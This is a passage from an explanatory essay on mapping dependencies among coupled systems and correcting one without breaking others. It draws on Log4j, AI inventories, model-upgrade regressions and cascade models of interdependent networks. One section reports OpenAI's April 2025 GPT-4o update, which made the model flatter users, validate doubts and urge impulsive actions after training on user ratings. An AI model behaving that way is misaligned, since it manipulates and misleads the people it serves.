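Cutting P's reliance on C lowers propagation cost the most of any single cut, but P and F still depend on each other. Cutting F's reliance on P lowers the cost less, but it is the only single cut that removes every cycle, because no other link is in both cycles. The remaining dependencies then follow the order F, O, C, P, T, A.

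The two measures disagree because propagation cost counts the pairs in which a change in one system can reach the other, while a cycle exists only where changes can travel both ways. Once the engineers cut F's reliance on P, the six systems form a single line, and a change at the front still reaches every system behind it. Any such line has a propagation cost above 50 per cent, however long it is, but its systems are easy to replace in order. A hundred systems in fifty separate pairs, where the two in each pair rely on each other, have a propagation cost of only 2 per cent, but there is no order in which to replace them.

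Cycles matter more than propagation cost for staged replacement, in which engineers swap systems in batches and get each batch working before they take out the next. Systems in the same cycle have to go in the same batch. Propagation cost is more useful for planning the work around a change, because it shows roughly how many systems engineers have to watch or retest. If they only retune F, they don't need an order of replacement, but they do need to know that the new number will reach every system.

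The cut can be temporary. The distributor could publish a fixed price list and let F forecast from that while engineers replace F, O, C and P in turn. With the replacement times assumed earlier, this would take 155 days, after which F could read P's prices again. Until then, forecasts would be worse and the distributor would have to do without special offers. Replacing T and A would bring the total to 210 days. Alternatively, the engineers could cut P's reliance on C and replace P and F together, which might suit a company with a good fallback for both.

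Cutting the fewest links is also not always the easiest option. A sensible plan would estimate the effort needed to cut each link, since two easy cuts might be better than one hard one. For large maps, even finding the smallest set of links is hard. No known method does this quickly in every case, so engineers use approximations.

A cycle doesn't by itself show that no staged path exists. Both breaking the cycle at any point, even for a few months, and replacing all its members together would also have to be intolerable.

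### Mozilla's redesign

Companies can also loosen the coupling permanently. Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin studied the Mozilla web browser and the Linux operating system in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006). They treated each source file as a system, recorded which files relied on which in a table called a design structure matrix, and used it to compute propagation costs.

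Mozilla began as a proprietary product. In its first open-source version, a change to one file could affect about 17 per cent of the files on average, against about 5 per cent in a version of Linux of similar size. Its developers then redesigned it to be more modular, so that its parts would depend less on one another. Afterwards the figure was about 3 per cent, lower than Linux's.

This is good evidence that coupling can change and be reversed, although Weizenbaum's "commitment" and Collingridge's entrenchment can make it sound like a fixed property of a technology or a one-way process. But the evidence comes from one redesign of one program, and the researchers call their results exploratory. One organisation controlled the code, and people could keep using an existing browser while the developers took the new one apart, whereas the food distributor would have to keep delivering bread during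 a redesign.

In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak applied the same kind of analysis to a large sample of software releases and found that most had one dominant cycle of files at their core. Developers still correct such programs all the time, because they release the whole program at once and can change every file in the cycle in one batch with little extra work. They can't do this when the parts of a cycle belong to different companies.

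### The Log4j flaw

In December 2021, thousands of organisations had to correct the same piece of software, Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record what they are doing. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers had accepted a feature meant to make it easier to store and retrieve data, but the feature also let attackers take control of a computer. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the flaw privately in November 2021, and somebody disclosed it publicly before the repaired version was ready.

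Google's researchers searched Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, and found that 35,863 packages, about 8 per cent of the total, used a vulnerable version of Log4j. A serious Java flaw typically affects about 2 per cent, according to Catalin Cimpanu's *Google: More than 35,000 Java packages impacted by Log4j vulnerabilities* (2021). Google's later count, limited to the part of Log4j that contained the flaw, was more than 17,000 packages, or about 4 per cent, according to Dark Reading's *The Log4j Flaw Will Take Years to Be Fully Addressed* (2021).

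Only about 7,000 of the packages in the larger count used Log4j directly. The rest depended on it through other packages, often several levels deep. According to Google's post, quoted in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability (Google)* (corbet, 2021), the flaw was more than one level down in more than 80 per cent of the packages, five levels down in a majority, and nine levels down in some. The repairs had to start with the deepest package. If each maintainer needs a week to test and release a new version, a package five levels up gets its repair after five weeks, even if nobody is slow. A dependency map therefore shows the order of the repairs, and its depth sets a minimum time for completing them.

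Maintainers fixed 4,620 packages, 13 per cent of those affected, in about a week. About 48 per cent had been fixed for earlier flaws, but those maintainers had much longer to do it. Cimpanu reports that some maintainers would have to wait weeks or months for other developers before they could act.

The US government's review of the episode, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), was more pessimistic. It calls the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" and expects vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about a year's work for 16 people. In an everyday example of the disturbance premise, organisations had to weigh the danger of leaving the flaw in place against the risk that installing the free repaired version would disrupt operations.

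The Board's forecast has held up so far. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025 and that about 13 per cent of those downloads still contained the flaw. Sonatype can count the downloads because it runs Maven Central, but it also sells products that deal with this problem, and download figures don't show how many running systems have the flaw.

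Most of the delay in replacing vulnerable versions of Log4j looks more like neglect than a sign that the flaw had become too embedded to remove. Sonatype found that, across open-source software generally, a safer version was already available for about 95 per cent of the vulnerable components that people downloaded, and only about 0.5 per cent had no fix at all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that such risks spread "because consumers don't move". Some of those consumers may have good reasons not to update, such as an old program that breaks with the new version. Nobody had to accept a collapse, either: the Board knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, and attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted.

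The Log4j flaw was also easier to correct than a flawed objective, because the new version did the same job without the dangerous feature, and no dependent program relied on the flaw. But correcting a forecast changes the number that every other system receives.

### How maps go wrong

Log4j had no "customer list", as the Board put it. Nobody knew who used it, and many organisations didn't know whether they did. The organisations that responded best already knew where Log4j was in their systems. AI models present the same difficulty, and in 2026 contractors could not certify that Anthropic's model Claude was gone from their systems.

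Unrecorded users are common because most tools for mapping dependencies list what a system is made of. But correcting a system requires a list of everything that relies on it, which its owner usually can't produce. At the distributor, a transport manager might copy F's forecast into a spreadsheet every Thursday to decide how many drivers to hire. The spreadsheet isn't on the list of systems, and F's engineers don't know about it.

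Engineers can look for such users in the request logs. They can also delay F's output on purpose and wait for complaints, which administrators call a scream test. The test works well for anything that runs daily. But T's provision is monthly and a budget may be yearly, so a user can go unnoticed during the test and fail long after the engineers have stopped looking.

Other links appear only under stress. The engineers left out O's use of P's prices because O can read a stored list. If the price of flour jumps, the stored list is wrong and O needs current prices from P. This creates a new cycle in which P needs C, C needs O, and O needs P. Cutting F's reliance on P no longer removes every cycle. The engineers could still replace F first, but they would need to cut a second link before replacing the other systems. The propagation cost stays at 75 per cent whether or not the engineers record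 the new link, because all four systems could already reach one another.

Shared fallbacks create similar links. Suppose the company plans to use the same six clerks to cover a failure of either O or A. On an ordinary day, neither system needs the other's staff. When both are out, clerks covering for one are unavailable to cover for the other, so the map would need an entry for the clerks.

Maps made from program code are most likely to miss dependencies that run through data. F never calls O, so a tool that reads code would find no link from F to O. But O's orders limit the sales that F learns from, and O depends on F, so the two form a loop that a price freeze would not break. A new forecaster trained on the same sales records would also expect poor districts to buy 800 loaves. To break the loop, the company could overstock a few shops for some weeks, so that their shelves never run empty,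 and train the new F on those sales. Some bread would go stale. The map does not show whether the other systems have adapted to F's fault, so that needs a separate check.

### Inventories of AI components

Companies increasingly publish a software bill of materials for conventional software, a machine-readable list of a program's components. Governments now want the same for AI. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements, grouped into seven clusters. The group asks for the components of each system, the flow of data between them and to outside services, the datasets, and each model's lineage, meaning the earlier models its makers built it from. It notes that recording which components contain which others makes it possible to build a dependency graph. It also stresses that the scheme is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue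 New SBOMs for AI Guidance* (2026) presents the scheme as an aid to supply chain transparency.

In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaced a 2021 baseline. The new baseline applies to all software, including AI and software that customers rent as an online service, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026).

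If companies filled in the G7 list honestly, it would cover much of what a map needs, including the data links that code doesn't show. Current records are much less complete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated an inventory for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public store of AI models. They used an open-source tool that fills in whatever it can extract from a model's public pages and scores the result out of 100.

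The average score was 54, and no model scored above 69. Even these scores are inflated, because every model got 20 points for fields that mainly describe the inventory file itself, such as its format and serial number. On the documentation specific to AI, such as training data and known limitations, the average was under 20 per cent. Only 38,542 models, about 39 per cent, declared any dataset, and only 211 had a description with real content.

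Publishers aren't responsible for all the missing entries. No model had an entry for its degree of autonomy or the standards it complies with, which suggests that the tool can't find those details or that the pages have no place for them. But someone trying to correct a flaw that came from training data most needs the dataset entry, which is missing for three in five models. Existing entries may also be wrong, since the score measures only whether a field is filled in.

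Other researchers map dependencies starting from the code. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes an inventory of neural networks drawn from 55,997 public repositories that use PyTorch, a common toolkit for building them. The inventory can show which modules developers reuse, but not which businesses run the resulting networks.

Agents are harder to map than models because they act on other systems. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) selected 30 widely used agents from 95 candidates and tried to fill in 45 fields for each from public documents. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, mostly about safety and about how the agents interact with other software and websites. A dependency map would need the information on interactions. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers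 offered substantive comments.

The index is thorough, but it covers only public, general-purpose products. It excludes systems that companies build for their own use, so it would not include the distributor's six or most of the links between any company's agents and its ordering, pricing or payroll. Companies have to map those themselves.

Staufer and colleagues also found that nearly all the agents rely on the GPT, Claude and Gemini families of models. Two products from competing firms may therefore share a dependency that neither firm's customers have written down. Suppose all six of the distributor's systems run on one outside model, M, which needs none of them. Adding M to the map creates no new cycle, and M goes to the front of the order of replacement. The propagation cost even falls, from 75 per cent to 69 per cent, because M depends on nothing and lowers the average. Yet withdrawing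 M would stop all six systems on the same day. Engineers should therefore check how far a change in each system can reach, as well as the average, and note who decides when that system stops.

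## Checking whether fixing one system makes others fail

Correcting errors in the forecast, F, differs from repairing F after a crash, because the systems that read F may have adapted to its errors. After a crash, engineers try to restore yesterday's behavior, which those systems already suit. A correction changes a forecast that still arrives on time, after other systems have had years to adapt to it. Engineers usually check a repair by comparing the new output with last week's, but a successful correction fails that check because last week's output contained the flaw.

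### Two errors that cancel out

With bread, O passed F's shortfall on to the bakeries, but suppose milk is different. Shops phone the depot when they run out of milk, and those calls are in O's training data but not in F's. People in one district want 100 crates a week. F forecasts 80, because its scoring still favours low guesses. O has learned to order 1.25 times the forecast, so it orders 100 crates. No engineer wrote that rule, and nobody would find it by reading O's code.

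Dairies need their advances before O places any orders, so for milk C works directly from the forecast and has no phone calls to learn from. C advances money for 80 crates, and the dairies borrow to cover the other 20.

The table shows what happens under each possible fix. The last column adds up how far O and C are from the 100 crates that people want.

| What engineers change | F forecasts | O orders | C funds | Total error |
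|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| F only | 100 | 125 | 100 | 25 |
| O only (drop the 1.25) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| C only (add a 1.25) | 80 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| F and O together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Fixing F alone puts credit right, but O overshoots by 25 per cent and the extra milk spoils. A manager who compared the two weeks might reasonably conclude that the new forecast was a mistake and bring back the old one. Fixing O alone leaves the shops 20 crates short.

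Adding the same multiplier to C removes the whole error and changes only one system, but it also makes a second system rely on F's fault. If engineers later correct F, both O and C will overshoot, for a total error of 50 instead of 25. Each patch like this improves the service while making the eventual correction more disruptive, so the problem can grow for years unnoticed.

To fix F and O together, engineers must know that O compensates and have the authority to change it. Both changes must also take effect between one order and the next. Raising F's forecast by 2 per cent a week, which would have worked for bread, works for milk only if O relearns quickly. If O retrains every week on recent orders, the overshoot never exceeds about two crates, but if it retrains once a year, the overshoot reaches the full 25 crates within twelve weeks.

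### Correction cascades and Hyrum's law

A correction cascade is a chain of errors that starts when engineers fix a fault that other systems had adapted to. The term comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, where it has a narrower meaning. A team that has a model for one problem trains a small second model to adjust its output for a slightly different problem. Another team then adjusts the second model's output in the same way. Eventually, improving any one model makes the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an "improvement deadlock".

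The milk orders are closer to another of their examples, in which a model uses a badly calibrated signal from another system. The model has probably adjusted to the error, so correcting the signal without notice will disrupt it. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old signal until engineers have vetted the new one. The distributor could publish the corrected forecast under a new name. C would switch to it at once, and O would keep using the old forecast until its engineers had removed the multiplier. The two systems could then be fixed separately, though somebody would have to maintain both forecasts in the meantime.

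Sculley and colleagues also describe undeclared consumers, such as the transport manager with the spreadsheet, who use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. A correction may disrupt their work too, and nobody will have warned them. Hidden feedback loops are harder to find, because the systems influence each other only through the outside world. In their example, two investment companies each use a stock-market model, and improving one model changes how the other trades. The distributor might have such a loop with a rival that buys from the same dairies. If O suddenly orders 125 crates, the dairies run low, and the rival's software may start ordering earlier. Neither company's map would show the link. The paper draws on engineers' experience and doesn't measure how common these problems are.

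Hyrum's law generalises the point about undeclared consumers. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who had worked on large software migrations, observed that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its makers promised. If F's forecast always arrives at four in the morning, or is always rounded to the nearest ten, someone will have built a schedule or a spreadsheet around that. Users come to depend on faults in the same way. The law is a rule of thumb that gives good reason to expect a correction to disturb someone, but it doesn't show how much a given dependant matters, and the disturbance might take five minutes to fix.

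### What breaks when a language model changes

The best recent measurements come from language models, because their suppliers replace them often. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) gives a replacement cycle of about twelve months. Replacing a model differs from correcting one, but it shows how much behaviour can change while the interface stays the same.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each question 50 times. They counted a change in a question's success rate as reliable only if it was at least 20 percentage points and statistically significant. On every upgrade and every type of question, the newer model was reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher on average than GPT-5.4 on hard mathematics, but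 did reliably worse on 6 per cent of those questions.

Some of the losses came from formatting. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but almost the same when the markers ignored small formatting differences. A person might not notice these differences, but they might break a program that reads the answer. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models neither always passed nor always failed, so routine tasks would probably show less change.

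Automated judges, which companies use to rate search results, also change when the model behind them does. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports a 22.6 per cent regression rate, meaning loss of abilities the older version had, when the underlying model moved from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0. The rate was only 6.7 per cent for the move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but moving back lost 21.8 per cent of what the newer model got right. A rollback can therefore also disrupt systems that have come to rely on the new version.

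Few developers seem to check whether changing one system makes others fail. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. About 93 per cent of the changes kept the program's structure and swapped in a new model name, and only 4.5 per cent of the developers' notes mentioned an evaluation or regression test. Some programs failed without any visible error, including one for identifying animal breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

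Kim also found that more heavily adapted programs take more work to change. Programs that only sent instructions to a model needed a median of 6 new lines, while those whose developers had trained the model further on their own examples needed nearly 700, though there were only 62 of these. In a smaller, hand-checked sample, the more heavily adapted programs still needed at least thirty times as many lines as the simple ones. Public code includes many small projects, and companies may test more carefully.

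### Two attempts to change GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

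OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was very fast for a system with 500 million weekly users, the figure given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But the correction was easy because the old version still existed and nobody had had time to adapt to the new one. The rollback also left older faults in place. Months later OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

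On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without advance notice. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes many angry users, including one who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and emotional nuance. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it again. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post in which he called the sudden removal of models that people used in their workflows a mistake.

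Willison says one aim of this removal was to spare people from choosing among models, and OpenAI didn't present it as a cure for flattery. It still shows that people who have adapted to a system's behaviour can get that system restored within days, even when its supplier considers the replacement better.

OpenAI handled the later retirement differently. It said in January that it had used the complaints to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, adding settings for warmth and style, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). It gave two weeks' notice and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business customers could keep it in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 2027 as the end of programmers' access.

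Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of users still begged Altman to keep the model. The 0.1 per cent probably understates people's attachment to GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. But while the company had to reverse the change within days in August, the same change went through six months later, once OpenAI had improved the substitute and let most users move at their own pace.

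### When sharing one model makes correction easier

The April rollback suggests an objection to the argument from dependence, which is that a flaw is easier to correct when many systems share the model that contains it. A single update to that model corrects them all, whereas engineers would have to find and fix each system separately if every one had its own model with its own version of the flaw.

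The comparison with Log4j supports this. Vulnerable copies of Log4j remained for years on machines run by thousands of organisations, whereas OpenAI ran GPT-4o itself. The April case wasn't unique, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it.

A shared update also reaches every system that has adapted to the flaw, all on the same day. Suppose 100 equal-sized distributors use one shared forecaster, which predicts 80 crates for each when people want 100. Some distributors have learned to multiply the forecast by 1.25. The update removes an error of 20 crates at each distributor that hasn't adapted and creates an error of 25 at each one that has. If 10 have adapted, the total error in orders falls from 1,800 crates to 250. If more than 44 have adapted, the total error rises until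 enough of them stop multiplying. The age of the flaw therefore matters a great deal, since distributors can't adapt to a flaw in three days but may well do so in a year.

A supplier can avoid some of this trade-off by running both versions for a time, so that each customer can switch after removing its own workaround. OpenAI does this for some organisations, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises programmers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety requires faster action. Customers may therefore have less time to prepare when a flaw is especially harmful.

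Many customers switch from retired models only after the shutdown date, despite advance notice. Kim estimates that 82 per cent of moves were late, although many of those developers reported no breakage. With Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89 per cent of moves were late, compared with 13 per cent when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one service. Leaving that service required customers to rewrite their code, which may have encouraged them to plan, so the longer notice may not explain the whole difference.

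### Running the old and new systems in parallel

Engineers can look for a correction cascade before it happens by running the corrected system next to the old one. For the distributor, the procedure would be:

1. Run the old F and the corrected F on the same sales records, and let only the old one feed the live systems.
2. Feed the corrected forecasts to test copies of O, C and every other system downstream, without letting their outputs take effect.
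3. Compare those outputs with an independent measure of demand, such as sales in a few deliberately overstocked shops.
4. Check each product and district separately.
5. Adjust the systems that went wrong, and run the test again.
6. Switch one district over before the rest.

If the engineers compared only the two forecasts, they would see 80 become 100, as they intended. They would discover the problem only when the test copy of O ordered 125. Comparing O's new orders with its old ones isn't enough either, because the old bread orders were wrong. An average over all districts could also hide errors if one district had too much milk and another too little. The test also has to last long enough to include rare jobs, such as T's monthly tax provision.

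Engineers need to test systems built on language models repeatedly, because the same question can produce different answers. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of smaller models, in which asking each question once missed 42 per cent of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged a quarter of the questions that hadn't changed. Engineers should also adapt the written instructions before they judge a new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* points out that instructions and model are coupled, so a good replacement can look bad with instructions that suited its predecessor. In the same way, the corrected F looks bad as long as O still multiplies by 1.25.

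The work gets quicker with practice. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio built a set of test tasks, ran them on each new model, and rewrote the instructions for whatever failed. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the company says its method cuts that to a couple of weeks.

Parallel running can detect only the differences that somebody measures. Before the April update, OpenAI tried the new GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before launch measured flattery, and the company released the update.

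The method also misses feedback loops, because no one supplies the milk that a test copy orders. The trial in one district is meant to catch these, but it can hide problems that a full rollout would cause. If O over-orders in one district, the dairies can divert milk from elsewhere, but they can't do this if every district switches in the same week.

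## Estimating how much can be removed at once

During a trial in one district, the others can help. As engineers take more districts offline in the same week, less help is available, and eventually the systems still running may be unable to support one another. This causes a cascading failure, in which each failed part disables parts that depend on it. Network scientists have a simplified model of such failures for calculating the largest number of districts that can safely go offline at once.

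### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks whose members depend on each other, such as a power grid and the computers that control it. The computers need electricity, and the power stations need the computers.

The distributor's six systems are too few for this model, which works with averages. Suppose instead that the distributor belongs to a national group with 1,000 depots, each with its own forecaster, F, and ordering system, O. The forecasters share sales data with one another, and the ordering systems swap spare stock with one another. Each system has four such links on average. The links are random, so a depot's data links and stock links usually lead to different depots.

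In the model, a system works only if its partner at the same depot is working, because O needs a forecast and F needs the sales that O's orders make possible. It must also be linked, directly or through others, to the main connected group in its own network.

Suppose engineers take out some of the forecasters in order to replace them. The failure spreads like this:

1. The ordering systems at those depots stop.
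2. Some forecasters elsewhere lose their only route to the main group. They stop, and so do their partners.
3. The gaps among the ordering systems cut off more ordering systems, and their forecasters stop too.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no more systems lose their route.

### The equation and its threshold

Let p be the share of depots that the engineers leave alone, k the average number of links, and P the share still working when the cascade ends. A depot is working at the end if three things are true:

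- The engineers left it alone. The chance of this is p.
- Its forecaster has at least one link to a working forecaster. It has k links on average and a share P of them lead to working depots, which makes kP useful links. When links are random, the chance of having no useful link is exp(−kP), so the chance of having at least one is 1 − exp(−kP).
- Its ordering system has at least one link to a working ordering system. The chance is the same, but the links are separate.

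Multiplying the three gives

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

P appears on both sides because each depot's survival depends on the survival of others. Buldyrev and colleagues reach an equivalent result by following the cascade stage by stage, and their simulations agree closely with it. When a network depends on no other, its members need links to survivors only within that network, so the equation is P = p(1 − exp(−kP)), without the square.

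To find the threshold, write x for kP and rearrange the equation for the pair:

kp = x / (1 − exp(−x))²

As x falls, the right-hand side falls to a minimum of 2.4554 at x = 1.2564, then rises again. So if kp is below 2.4554, only x = 0 satisfies the equation, and nothing is left working. (The paper's abstract gives 2.445, but its derivation gives 2.4554.) For a single network, the right-hand side is x / (1 − exp(−x)), which falls steadily to 1 as x shrinks to zero. The working part of a single network therefore shrinks gradually to nothing as kp falls to 1.

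The difference comes from squaring the chance that a depot still has a working link, because each depot needs one in both networks. When few depots are left, that chance is small and its square is much smaller, so a small surviving group can stay connected in one network but not in both at once.

### From the threshold to a batch size

With four links per system, the equations give these results:

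| Share of depots removed | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% |
| A tenth | 87% | 84% |
| A quarter | 71% | 64% |
| A third | 61% | 50% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The figures start below 100 per cent because, by chance, a few systems have no links to the main group. The pair collapses once the engineers have removed 38.6 per cent of the depots, when the share still working falls abruptly from 31 per cent to zero.

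The point past which removal causes collapse can be measured, but it only limits how much can be out at the same time. If each batch was running again before the next one stopped, the engineers could replace all 1,000 forecasters in ten batches of 100, with 84 per cent of the depots working throughout. If none of the batches were restored, removing three would reduce the service to 56 per cent, and removing a fourth would stop it completely.

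Batches of a third would also work, with half the depots running at the worst moment. If each batch takes 30 days, three large batches take 90 days and ten small ones take 300. The total loss of work is similar, equivalent to 41 full days of normal service for the large batches and 36 for the small ones. The main advantage of small batches is a larger margin for error. With a third of the depots out, unrelated faults in another 5 or 6 per cent would bring down the rest, whereas with a tenth out it would take faults in more than a quarter. Large batches remove the last flawed forecaster seven months sooner.

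The largest safe batch is 1 − 2.4554/k, where k is the number of links. That is 59 per cent for six links, 18 per cent for three, and less than 2 per cent for 2.5. With 2.5 links, the engineers would need 57 batches, which would take more than four and a half years at 30 days each. Below 2.4554 links, the pair of networks can't work even when nobody touches it. In this model, any pair that works can therefore be replaced in small enough batches, so the premise that there is no staged path is false. The staged path may still be too slow for a harmful flaw.

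### How a collapse unfolds

The cascade can be misleading to watch. Suppose the engineers remove 40 per cent of the depots, which is slightly too many. Stage by stage, the share still working is 53, 43, 39, 36, 34, 33, 31, 30, 28, 27, 25, 22, 18, 11 and finally 0 per cent. The losses shrink until the eighth stage, when a manager might reasonably conclude that the cascade was nearly over, but after that they grow.

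Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*, explain the slow middle stretch of the cascade. At first each failure causes less than one further failure on average, because the networks are still well connected. As links disappear, this average slowly rises to about one, and the cascade can continue at that rate for a long time. Whether it then dies out or grows out of control depends on chance. The slow stretch lasts longer in larger networks.

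An operator who counts new failures at each stage therefore learns more than one who tracks only how much is still running. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, suggests that the slow stretch is also the time to intervene, because a few repairs could stop the cascade then.

### The Italian blackout of 2003

The best-known illustration of the model is Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review with the same title as the original paper, attributes the blackout to the coupling between the power and communication networks. In its example of the model running on a map of the real Italian networks, one power station fails and four servers lose power. Three more servers lose contact with the main communication network, the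 stations that depend on them shut down, and the blackout spreads to more than half of the system.

UCTE, the association of European grid operators, gives a different account in its official report, *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). The trouble began in Switzerland at 03:01, when current jumped from a power line to a tree and the line shut down. A second Swiss line took on much of the load. It could carry the excess for about 15 minutes, but the operators didn't know this. Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss control centre phoned its Italian counterpart and asked it to cut imports by 300 megawatts. The cut took ten more minutes and was too small. At 03:25 the second line also shut down after current jumped to a tree. The remaining lines into Italy shut down within about 12 seconds, and two and a half minutes later the Italian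 grid collapsed.

UCTE lists four main reasons: the first line couldn't be reconnected, the operators showed too little urgency, the Italian grid became unstable, and trees stood too close to the lines. None of these is a failure of the communication network. Valdez and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the original model, concede that the model doesn't apply directly to power grids and their control systems, and that the 2010 journal version mentioned them only as an illustration. A piece of a power grid can keep running after it separates from the rest, which the model doesn't allow. But Valdez and colleagues also maintain that control system failures often play a crucial part in real blackouts.

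The blackout fits the comparison of waiting time and replacement time better than it fits the model. The second line could stay overloaded for 15 minutes, and the response took 20. The operators could have used a better remedy by stopping Italy's pumps, which were using about 3,500 megawatts to move water uphill into storage.

The collapse was also temporary. Power returned to nearly all of northern Italy before 08:00, to the centre around noon, to the rest of the mainland by 17:00 and to Sicily at 21:40. UCTE says recovery might have been quicker if more power stations had been able to keep themselves running or start without outside power.

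The sudden joint collapse does occur in physical systems. In 2023, physicists including Shlomo Havlin, one of the original modellers, tested it with two superconducting films separated by a layer that conducts heat but blocks electric current. Where one film stops superconducting, it heats up, and the heat disrupts the other film. The coupled films lost their superconductivity abruptly, whereas each film alone loses it gradually. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it can't show whether companies or computer systems depend on each other in the same way.

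### Partial dependence and distance

The model assumes that every system fails as soon as its partner does. If some depots have a fallback, such as the rule "order what sold last week", fewer failures cross from one network to the other. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, give the share of dependent systems at which the collapse stops being abrupt:

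q = 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1)/k

For four links this is exactly one half. Their version differs slightly from the original in that the same share of systems fails at random in both networks. By their equations, a fully dependent pair collapses after about 22 per cent of each network has failed. If half the systems have their own fallback, the pair shrinks gradually and breaks up only at 50 per cent. The distributor could therefore raise its largest safe batch by adding fallbacks before the correction starts, without replacing anything.

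Which depots get a fallback also matters. Some real networks have hubs, meaning a few members with far more links than the rest. In a single network, hubs protect against random failures, because most failures miss them. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that among dependent networks with the same average number of links, those with hubs are more vulnerable to random failures, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail with it. Later work that Valdez and colleagues summarise found that making the most connected members independent helps much more than making members independent at random.

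Geography can make interdependence more dangerous. Bashan and colleagues also studied networks laid out as square grids, where each member connects only to its nearest neighbours. If the partners sit at random places on the two grids, any share of dependent systems, however small, makes the collapse abrupt. When half the systems are dependent, the grids collapse while about half of the original network is still working, so there is little warning.

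This is less alarming for the distributor than it sounds, because each F depends on the O in its own building. Valdez and colleagues report that random removal leads to a gradual decline when partners are no more than about eight steps apart on the grid. But even with partners in the same place, the collapse can become abrupt again if the data links run across the whole country.

Replacing one region at a time may also be dangerous. In some of these spatial models, a hole above a certain size spreads until it destroys the whole network, while a smaller hole stays where it is. The critical size doesn't grow with the network, so removing 50 neighbouring depots at once might be dangerous even in a group of 100,000. Engineers who want to switch over one district as a trial should first check that its neighbours can do without it.

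### Small groups and recovery

The original model also assumes that a system must belong to the main group to work. In *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components*, Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016) let a system work in any connected group of at least a given size. If two connected systems are enough, the pair of networks declines gradually and breaks up when kp reaches 1, as a single network does. With four links, that means 75 per cent removal instead of 38.6 per cent. If a group needs three or more members, the collapse is abrupt but takes more removal than in the original model. So before a large correction, the distributor could arrange for neighbouring depots to share data and stock in small groups that can manage without the rest.

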